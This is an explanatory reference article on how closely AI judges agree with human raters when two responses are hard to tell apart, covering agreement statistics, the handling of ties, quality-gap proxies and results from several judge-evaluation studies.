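# How well AI judges agree with human raters when two responses are hard to tell apart

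## What are AI judges, and what makes two responses hard to tell apart?

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess the output of language models. It either picks the better of two responses to a prompt or scores a single response. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, to pick the best of several drafts, and to label the data on which they train new models. People can do all of this, and developers usually want the judge to reproduce their preferences, but people are slow and expensive. In an early systematic study of AI judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their human raters $20 for every 20 questions.

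Zheng and colleagues tried two basic formats. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two responses and names the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads one response and rates it from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference answer, which is a trusted solution for the judge to check responses against. Their pairwise instructions tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to disregard the order and length of the responses. The judge must explain itself briefly, then finish with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie.

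In one of their cases, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's purchases of bonds affect daily life and wants three examples. The first response, from a model not trained for conversation, repeats three times that the money supply will increase. The second, from a model that was, gives a short paragraph each to interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, called the first response repetitive and chose the second, which few people would dispute. But GPT-4 also called the second response accurate, when it is only mostly accurate. It suggests that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, but they normally push them down. Missing this error didn't lead GPT-4 to the wrong choice because the first response was so poor, but it could have if the first response had been equally fluent and right about mortgage rates.

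Like an AI judge, a reward model evaluates responses, but it returns only a number, without an explanation. Developers train it on comparisons made by people or by a judge until it gives the preferred response in each pair the higher number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, stresses that only the difference between two such numbers is meaningful. Developers can quickly change a prompted judge's criteria by editing its written instructions, but they have to retrain a reward model to change the criteria it learned from comparisons. The two categories overlap in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats AI judges as a form of generative reward modeling, and developers can also train a judge on human votes.

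### How preference pairs train a model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Some developers train a reward model on many such pairs, then have the main model write new responses and adjust it so that those the reward model scores highly become more likely. Others adjust the main model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this type, makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

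The label sets the direction of the adjustment in both cases, and the training procedure has no separate way to detect a wrong label. Either a person or an AI judge can supply the label, working from much the same instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the large research interest in AI judges to the cost of human preference data. If AI judges are to stand in for people, it matters how often the two agree and on which pairs.

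### Agreement, chance and ties

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two raters prefer the same response. Zheng and colleagues compute it as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen human rater cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge guessed. Chance agreement is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% when a tie is a third equally common label. It is higher when some labels are more common than others. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each choose label A 95% of the time and label B otherwise, and who would agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

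Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It takes the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The following example uses invented counts for 200 pairs that a judge and a human have both rated.

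| | Human prefers A | Human prefers B | Human calls a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 51 | 9 | 13 | 73 |
| Judge prefers B | 9 | 51 | 13 | 73 |
| Judge calls a tie | 13 | 13 | 28 | 54 |
| Total | 73 | 73 | 54 | 200 |

Suppose an evaluator drops every pair that either rater called a tie. The raters agree on 102 of the remaining 120 pairs, or 85%. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is 0.70. If the evaluator keeps the ties, with the same verdicts, the raters agree on 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. Chance agreement would then be 34%, so kappa falls to 0.47.

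Kappa can fall further when raters prefer one model much more often than the other. In another 200 invented pairs, without ties, both raters prefer the stronger model's response on 164 pairs and the other model's on 6. They split on the remaining 30, evenly in each direction. Raw agreement is again 85%, but two raters choosing at random, while favouring the stronger model at the same rate, would agree on 81% of pairs, so kappa is only 0.20.

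Published agreement rates also rise when ties are excluded. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included and 85% of 859 votes without them. They also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 reversed it when the two responses swapped places, so the 85% excludes those pairs too.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including several models released that year. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, and kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. Most of the drop seems to come from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement under the benchmark's balanced labels, but that cannot be the whole explanation.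 Balanced labels keep chance agreement low, and a chance level of one third would only reduce 85% raw agreement to a kappa of about 0.78. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to observed agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

Chance does account for sizeable gaps elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.51.

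Dropping ties is only one way to handle them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares it with counting a tie as half a vote for each model and with counting every tie against one fixed model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes public arenas, where visitors vote between two anonymous models. These arenas treat a draw as a judgment that the models are equally good, and move their ratings towards each other.

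The choice matters especially for close pairs because they are more likely to end in ties. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that two models tend to tie more often when the margin between them is smaller (a correlation of −0.575). AI judges behave similarly. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search passages of known relevance and declared more ties when the two passages' grades were closer. With ties removed, even the weakest model scored above 85%. An agreement rate without ties is a reasonable measure of how often two raters agree when both have a clear opinion, but it leaves out many of the pairs that this reference is about.

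### Measuring the quality gap

To test whether agreement falls as two responses get closer in quality, a study needs a way to estimate the quality gap, which is how much better one response is than the other. Researchers have used at least four different proxies for it.

The easiest measure of difficulty to obtain is the difference in win rates between the two models that wrote the responses, since it requires no extra labelling. Zheng and colleagues used it when they plotted GPT-4's agreement with people for each pair of models. But it can mislead about how hard two particular responses are to tell apart. If one model fails at arithmetic and the other at poetry, each might win half their contests even though every pair is easy to judge. A strong and a weak model may also give the same correct answer to a simple question. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) avoided this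 problem by having judges compare school texts and student essays that people had scored individually. They say they know of no dataset with such scores for the settings where people mostly use AI judges, such as leaderboards.

A second measure is the difference between the two responses' scores. The scores may come from people, as in Brocai and Becker's essay ratings, which run from 1 to 6 and so cannot distinguish a true tie from a difference too small to register. They may also come from models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs and averaged how far each scored the chosen response above the rejected one. For one pair the average was −5.86, so the reward models strongly favoured the response labelled as rejected. Either the label or the reward models were wrong, but the score difference does not show which.

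AI judges' scores are often too coarse to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four responses each. When the judge scored each response separately (pointwise), 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. Many of the tied responses did differ in quality. In a test with two responses per prompt, pointwise scoring achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice, while comparing the two responses directly (pairwise) achieved 61%. The judge's scores also correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. A judge can detect that some prompts get better responses than others and still be poor at ranking the responses to a single prompt.

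Researchers can also ask raters how strong their preferences are, as in the MultiPref dataset, where people mark each preference as clear or slight. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, tried several signals of strength on this dataset. Using agreement among annotators improved results on an outside benchmark by three percentage points over ordinary training. Response time did not work well, possibly because the annotators were answering other questions at the same time. Brocai and Becker warn that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement between annotators tracks the underlying gap between two responses.

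The last measure is objective correctness, which is available for mathematics, code and questions of fact. A known answer or a test determines which response is right and which is wrong. JudgeBench, a benchmark discussed in a later section, has labels of this kind. This measure has no degrees and has little to do with how the responses look, so two solutions may be identical until the final step and still differ as much as the measure allows.

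### Near-ties and subtle-error pairs

In this reference, a close pair is any two responses that a rater finds hard to tell apart. The pair may be a near-tie, in which the responses are almost equal in quality, or a subtle-error pair, in which one response is right and the other has an error that is hard to see. Whether a pair is close depends on the rater, since a mathematician may immediately see an error that a layperson would miss.

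Zheng and colleagues print an example of each. For the near-tie, they asked GPT-3.5 and another chatbot, Vicuna-13B, for business etiquette norms in Japan. Both produced tidy lists covering business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining, and a reader would find the two about equally useful. GPT-4 preferred the GPT-3.5 response when it came first, and its stated reason was that the response was more detailed and covered more topics. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 preferred the Vicuna response and gave much the same reason.

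The subtle-error pair answers the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, since the solutions run from −14 to 4. One response gives 19 with no working. The other solves the inequality correctly and lists the right range, but miscounts it as 20 integers. GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem independently before comparing the responses. Instead, it reproduced the faulty solution, including the miscount, and declared 20 the correct answer. GPT-4 had answered 19 when asked the question separately.

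A wrong verdict on the etiquette pair does little harm. Brocai and Becker quantify this for rankings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired comparisons, reversing one verdict changes how well the data fit the true ranking by exactly the size of the gap between the two items. The damage is therefore small when the gap is close to zero, and scattered errors on such pairs average out. Their argument is about recovering a ranking defined by people's preferences, and they expect it to matter less in practice where answers are verifiable and the candidates are well separated.

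It does not carry over to the integer pair. Suppose the miscount fooled half of all human raters. Their votes would split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would put the gap at zero, just as it would for the two lists about Japan, even though one of the integer answers is wrong. Used as a training label, GPT-4's verdict would reward a wrong answer with persuasive working over a correct answer with no working. One such label among many thousands may do no noticeable harm, but a judge that regularly made this mistake would teach the model being trained to give such wrong answers. Votes alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of close pair, so someone has to know the correct answer.

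## How far does agreement fall as the quality gap narrows?

Some fall is unavoidable. If two responses are equally good, there is no better one to find, and a judge will match whatever label the pair carries about half the time. If one response is far better, almost any competent rater will choose it. Thurstone's model of paired comparisons, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, describes the climb between these extremes with one number for each rater:

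chance of choosing the better response = Φ(gap / noise)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the noise measures how erratic the rater is, in the same units as the gap. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap equal to the noise gives 84%, and a gap of twice the noise gives 98%. A better judge has less noise and so reaches 84% at a smaller gap, but it is still at 50% when the gap is zero. An overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of gaps in the test as well as on the judge.

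### Gaps between models

Zheng and colleagues made an early measurement of this fall with MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without conversational training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of votes without ties. Across the 15 pairs of models, agreement fell from nearly 100% to 70% as the difference between the two models' win rates narrowed.

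So the 85% agreement depends partly on which models were compared. If all six had been about equally good, the same judge's agreement with human raters would probably have been closer to 70%.

The win-rate difference measures the gap between models, so part of the rise in agreement would occur even if the judge ignored the individual answers. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 95% of contests. A judge that always chose A would agree with them 95% of the time, but always choosing the same model would produce only 50% agreement if the two were evenly matched. The results for closely matched models are better evidence that GPT-4 could tell good answers from bad ones. Favouring one model gains little there, so GPT-4 must have reached 70% agreement mostly by detecting differences between particular answers.

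Even so, 70% probably overstates agreement on close pairs, because it averages over easy and hard questions and leaves out ties. On Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues found 64% agreement between GPT-4 and visitors on 3,066 votes with ties included. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes and raised agreement to 87% on the remaining 1,944.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the judges of search passages were usually right when they chose one passage over the other. But they tied on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, often because their preference flipped with the order of the passages.

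### Gaps between responses to one prompt

Landesberg measured gaps between the responses themselves. The benchmark takes its 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and has five responses to each. Two come from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The fifth is deliberately unhelpful and serves as a control. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Each response also has a stored reference score between 0 and 1.

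GPT-5 scored about two thirds of the comparisons between ordinary responses as ties. When GPT-5 and the human reference scores both rated one response higher, it was the same response 67.6% of the time. Agreement falls to 55.2% if a coin toss settles the ties, as it effectively does when a system must pick one response.

Agreement was much higher, at 98.2%, when an ordinary response was paired with a control response that was deliberately unhelpful. Adding these pairs to the test raised overall agreement from 67.6% to 88.2% and the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82. GPT-5 was no better at ranking the ordinary responses than before. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that easy pairs can hide poor performance on close ones.

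Even the correlation of 0.47 overstates how well GPT-5 ranked responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. Some prompts get better responses overall than others, and those differences account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

Landesberg therefore also measured what the judge's choices were worth:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

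Each term is an average reference score. Suppose four responses have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best choice scores 0.90 and a random choice averages about 0.74, so a judge that gives all four the same score recovers none of the possible gain on average. A judge that picks the first recovers the full gain, and mistakes among the other three hardly matter. Across the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It found the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, against roughly 25% for random choice. In 99% of cases, at least two responses tied for its highest score.

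GPT-5 could tell many of those tied responses apart when it compared them directly. Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs this way, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed. In direct comparison, it chose a response in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose steadily with the difference in reference scores, from 66.3% where the difference was small, still well above chance, to 94.1% where it was large.

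These 7,000 pairs include 500 easy control pairs, which raise both recovery rates (21% for separate scores and 61% for direct comparison). If GPT-5 judged all 500 correctly, leaving them out would lower its pairwise agreement only from 80.6% to about 79% (counting ties as half). The control pairs probably affect recovery more, because it gives more weight to pairs with large gaps.

Direct comparison lost its advantage over separate scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% of the possible gain with direct comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with direct comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. Direct comparison may therefore help with a particular pair but work less well than separate scoring for selecting from a larger set.

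The 79.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 21.0% from the main benchmark, since GPT-5 scored four responses separately in both cases. A sample of 40 prompts is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Where the reference scores came from

The reference scores add to the uncertainty. Landesberg took them as given from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and it is not clear from the paper whether people provided them. Chatbot Arena's visitors are unlikely to have voted on these responses, some of which come from models with custom instructions. But Landesberg also remarks that the pattern is not specific to human labels, which implies that people did provide the scores.

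Another possibility is that the later study took its reference scores from an earlier benchmark. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five model set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful, with reference scores from GPT-5. If the later study reused those scores, its main result compares GPT-5 with itself, and a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low. However, GPT-5.2 achieved a correlation of 0.87 on a sample of 500 prompts, far above any other judge in that comparison, as one might expect if a closely related model had produced the reference scores.

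The accuracy figures of 66.3% and 94.1% are therefore good evidence that agreement with this reference falls as the gap narrows, but weaker evidence about agreement with people.

Tests on other data depend less on the disputed scores. Landesberg ran the same kind of analysis on 512 mathematics prompts, where each response is either correct or incorrect, and found that separate scoring recovered about 30% of the possible gain. It recovered 49.5% on 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings and two responses per prompt. These results show that the low recovery is not confined to the main benchmark, although they don't measure accuracy by gap.

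The lowest recovery came from a pilot in which Llama-3.3-70B generated all four responses. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. Their scores correlated at 0.70 overall and 0.29 within a prompt, and the judge recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is imprecise. But sampling repeatedly from one model is a common way to produce candidates, and the judge then cannot rely on differences between models.

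### Gaps in human ratings

Human ratings of each response make it possible to measure the quality gap without relying on another model. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) obtained such ratings for 1,086 pieces of creative writing. Two experts scored each piece from 1 to 5, and a third reviewed the scores. Agreement between annotators was 81.5%. The researchers then used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to compare pieces whose scores differed by one to four points.

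| Difference in expert scores | Pairs | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy if noise stayed at its one-point level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 288 | 55.1% | 55% |
| 2 points | 209 | 63.5% | 60% |
| 3 points | 125 | 64.4% | 65% |
| 4 points | 53 | 56.2% | 69% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate the judge's noise at 7.85 points from the pairs one point apart. The last column uses Thurstone's formula to show the accuracy that this much noise would produce at each larger gap. The first three rows fit quite well, but the judge's actual accuracy drops at four points, where the choice should have been easiest.

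Zhao and colleagues think the series suggests that the judge tells responses apart best at a gap of two points, but there are too few data to establish this. If each pair counts as one observation, the 95% margin of error on the 53 most unequal pairs is about 13 percentage points either way, so the interval just about reaches the 69% that constant noise would predict. The reported counts also add up to 675 pairs with three judgments each, which doesn't match the 1,037 pairs with five judgments each in the description of the experiment.

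Accuracy at the smallest gap was 55.1%, with a margin of error of nearly six points on the same basis, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The narrow gap is only part of the reason, because Qwen3-14B generally judged this material poorly. Its accuracy never exceeded 65%, and when it scored pieces separately, its scores had almost no relation to the experts' (R² = 0.003). Accuracy at the same one-point gap might be much higher with a stronger judge or a task with clearer standards.

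Instead of scoring each response, people can rate how strongly they prefer one over the other. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 such comparisons on general questions, science, code and tasks in languages other than English. Three to five annotators rated each pair, saying whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and they could not declare a tie. Sorting the pairs by these ratings would let researchers directly test how often a judge agrees with people at different quality gaps.

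The way Wang and colleagues processed the ratings would limit such a test. For each pair, they averaged the three ratings closest to one another, and they removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Their consistency measure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, covers only the ratings left after this filtering. The filtering improves the data for training, but it also removes pairs that divided the annotators, some of which may have been close in quality. Wang and colleagues kept pairs whose average rounded to zero in the published data but did not train their reward models on them.

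The ratings may also mean different things in different parts of the dataset. Most pairs in the general, science and code portions cluster around a verdict of "better", while the multilingual pairs cluster around zero. Different companies supplied the annotators for these two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, a "slight" preference from one company's annotators could correspond to the same quality gap as a clear preference from the other's. Differences in judge accuracy between the two groups would then partly reflect the annotators' habits.

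### When the judge's own votes are tied

A judge's answers to narrower questions also help show whether a pair is difficult. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, tested this on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each judge compared about 2,000 pairs, then turned its mistakes into questions about which response better met a specific criterion. On 1,000 new pairs, it answered the relevant questions by voting for A, B or neither, and separately gave an overall verdict on each pair.

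When the votes for A and B were unequal, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall verdict matched the RewardBench label on 94.5% of pairs. When they were equal, it matched on 69.5%. Gemini Flash Lite's agreement fell from 88.0% to 67.9%. But votes were equal on only 3.5% of pairs for Flash and 2.6% for Flash Lite, or around 35 and 26 pairs, so the lower figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Qwen2-VL-7B, the weakest of the three, was almost as accurate on the 21.3% of pairs where its votes tied (66.7%) as on the rest (69.8%). For this model, tied votes were therefore a poor guide to which pairs were hard.

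Vote ties measure how difficult a pair is for the judge, which can differ from the quality gap, but they may help to identify near-ties. Lee and colleagues attributed 48% of the disagreements between Gemini 2.5 Flash's criterion votes and its overall verdict to responses with nearly the same meaning. The method can miss pairs with subtle errors, because a judge that accepts a persuasive wrong answer may favour it on every criterion, and the pair will then look like a clear case.

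RewardBench also has flaws that could raise some judges' accuracy, which makes the 94.5% less impressive. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's correct mathematics answers appear in one format and its incorrect answers in another, so a judge could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 also helped determine the labels for some of the harder chat pairs.

### How low agreement gets

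| Study | Judge | Measure of the gap | Reference label | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Difference in win rate between models | Human votes, without ties | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Landesberg | GPT-5, comparing directly | Difference in reference scores | Stored scores of unclear origin | 66.3% | 94.1% |
| Landesberg | GPT-5, scoring separately | Two ordinary responses, or one ordinary and one unhelpful | Stored scores of unclear origin, without ties | 67.6% | 98.2% |
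| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | One or four points between expert scores | Expert scores | 55.1% | 56.2% (64.4% at three points) |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal or unequal criterion votes | RewardBench labels | 69.5% | 94.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini Flash Lite | Equal or unequal criterion votes | RewardBench labels | 67.9% | 88.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Equal or unequal criterion votes | RewardBench labels | 66.7% | 69.8% |

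When the quality gap is small, Qwen3-14B agrees with human raters 55.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5 scores each response separately, its agreement is 67.6%, but this falls to 55.2% if ties count as half an agreement. The other small-gap figures are between 66% and 70%, about a third to two fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

The similarity of those figures is probably a coincidence, because each study separates small gaps from large ones differently, and their measures can't be converted into one another. A study that isolated still closer pairs would find lower agreement, whichever judge it used, so the figures don't establish 66% as a minimum.

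Nor do they reveal how much of the disagreement is the judge's fault. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, that the judge identifies it 80% of the time, and that the reference label does so equally often. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A judge that is right only 68% of the time would show the same agreement rate against perfect labels. Shared errors raise the rate, because when the same fluent mistake fools both the judge and the person who labeled the pair, the two still agree. Interpreting a rate of 68% on close pairs therefore requires an estimate of how reliable the labels are. For human labels, the usual starting point is how often two people agree on the same pairs.

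## How often would two people agree on the same close pairs?

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of first-turn votes and 82% of second-turn votes with ties excluded, and on 63% and 67% with ties included. These averages combine close pairs with pairs that have a clear winner, so they don't measure agreement on close pairs alone.

### Agreement between independent raters

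The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a strength, s, and uses the difference to predict a rater's choice:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal strengths give 50%, a difference of 0.4 gives 60%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's.

The calculation that gave 68% for two raters who are each right 80% of the time extends to any two raters whose mistakes are independent. If one picks the stronger response with probability p and the other with probability q, then:

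agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

The right-hand side multiplies the two raters' advantages over guessing together, so agreement falls towards 50% faster than accuracy does. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on only 52%.

A judge that agrees with people on 52% of near-ties may therefore be as good as a human rater. Even a judge that always found the stronger response would match a single rater only 60% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the other 40%. But choosing at random would give 50% agreement, and it takes about 2,400 pairs to measure agreement to within two percentage points. Agreement near chance on near-ties therefore does not show whether a judge is as good as a person or no better than random.

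The formula works best when the pairs are similarly difficult. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 75%, so the formula predicts 62.5% agreement. They actually agree on 67% of pairs, because the easy pairs raise agreement more than the hard pairs lower it.

### Comparing a judge with a majority

Many evaluators compare the judge with the majority vote of several people. A majority is usually more accurate than any one of its members, so this favours the judge if the human agreement rate comes from comparing one person with another. The table shows the expected agreement for independent, equally accurate raters.

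| Accuracy of each rater | Two raters | One rater and the majority of three others | One rater and a majority of three that includes that rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 52% | 53% | 76% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 91% |

Two people who are each right 90% of the time would agree with each other 82% of the time. An AI judge with the same accuracy would agree with the majority of three such people 88% of the time, so it would appear to do better than a person. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of language models, makes a similarly unequal comparison. It reports the average correlation between pairs of human raters, but correlates its AI judge with the consensus of all three. The two correlations were similar, but a judge somewhat less reliable than any one of the raters could have achieved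 that result.

The last column has the opposite problem. When a person's own vote counts towards the majority, even three people guessing at random will each match the majority 75% of the time.

*Rating Roulette* may overstate human accuracy relative to that of the AI judges. On 761 MT-Bench examples with at least two human ratings, Haldar and Hockenmaier report human accuracy of 0.827 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, similar to kappa, that can handle different numbers of raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the difference to chance agreement, but they define accuracy as agreement with the majority human vote, while alpha compares raters with one another. If each person's vote counted toward the majority, it raised human accuracy but not the judges' accuracy. That would help explain why people lead the best judge, Qwen 3, by 11 percentage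 points in accuracy but by only 0.05 in alpha.

The alpha of 0.478 is also consistent with the lower figures from Zheng and colleagues, which are 63% and 67% with ties included. If chance agreement is one third, that alpha corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. The conversion is rough because this version of alpha treats a tie as a smaller disagreement than a vote for the other response.

### When the judge and the rater share a bias

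A judge's mistakes may not be independent of a person's, because both may favor the same irrelevant feature. Suppose each picks the longer response 80% of the time, and the longer response is better in half the pairs. They agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), yet each is right only half the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still 0.36 if the longer response is equally likely to come first or second.

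A bias that a judge shares with people can make it agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer the longer response, two people chosen at random agree on 58% of pairs. A judge that always picks the longer response agrees with a random person on 70% of pairs, even though it compares only length.

This complicates the best-known comparison between AI judges and people. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and conclude that GPT-4 closely matches the majority. If all pairs were equally hard, the independence formula would imply that people are right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94% of the time. But the same agreement rates could also arise if GPT-4 favored features that most people like, and did so more strongly than people do.

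The two percentages also cover different sets of votes. Only GPT-4's percentage excludes verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, and those pairs were probably among its hardest. With ties and reversals included, GPT-4's 66% on each turn lies between the two human figures, so there is no clear difference between GPT-4 and the human raters.

### Do people agree less on close pairs?

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, gives some direct evidence that people agree less on close pairs. Three people rated each comparison between two models. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models, and was lower when the models had similar win rates. GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench also fell when the models had similar win rates, so part of that fall would probably have occurred with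 a human judge too.

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses, each with votes from two crowdworkers and two people who hold a graduate degree in a relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank*. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted preferences as diverging if people favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

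Random error could account for much of that. Four independent raters who are each right 90% of the time would split on 34% of pairs. But Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement reflects differences in taste. They classified samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on by hand and found that verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a reader could reasonably want either.

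This classification shows that the responses differed in length, but not that length decided the votes. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would give better evidence. Someone who prefers short answers should make the same choice each time, while someone who was guessing would often choose differently. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks lack repeat ratings.

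The evidence of systematic disagreement is stronger for mental-health experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated individual AI responses, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. When one expert gave a high score, others tended to give a low one. The paper attributes this pattern to their different clinical frameworks.

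The cause of a split doesn't affect how often two randomly chosen people agree. If 60% choose A, two people agree 52% of the time, whether people are unsure or have firm but different tastes. But when an evaluator adds more raters, the majority becomes more likely to choose the better response if people are making random mistakes, whereas if they have different tastes, it only shows which response is more popular.

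A vote can be tied because raters strongly prefer opposite responses, rather than because they think the two are equally good. People significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

On MultiPref, an AI judge tested by Zhang and colleagues named a winner on 76.0% of pairs where people had strong opposing preferences and on 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. It named a winner on only 42.6% of pairs that most people had called ties. The judge could recognise some near-ties, but whether it named a winner did not indicate whether people would be divided.

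### Forced choice and reasonable disagreement

One person may also find both verdicts reasonable. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So in at least 41% of the disagreements, a rater found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but was not willing to switch to it.

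A vote for A or B does not record whether the rater found both responses reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish between a forced choice, where the rater must select one answer, and a response set, where the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices reveal how common each response set is only if raters are instructed what to do when several answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, many different patterns of opinion could have produced the same votes.

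An invented example shows how this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people find one response clearly better in 40 of 100 pairs and consider either choice reasonable in the other 60, where they pick the longer response if forced to choose. Judge X rates all 100 pairs as people do but breaks ties by picking the shorter response, so its agreement is 40%. Judge Y gets 10 of the clear pairs wrong but picks the longer response in all 60 close pairs, so its agreement is 90%. The evaluator would choose Judge Y, even though it made 10 real mistakes and Judge X made none.

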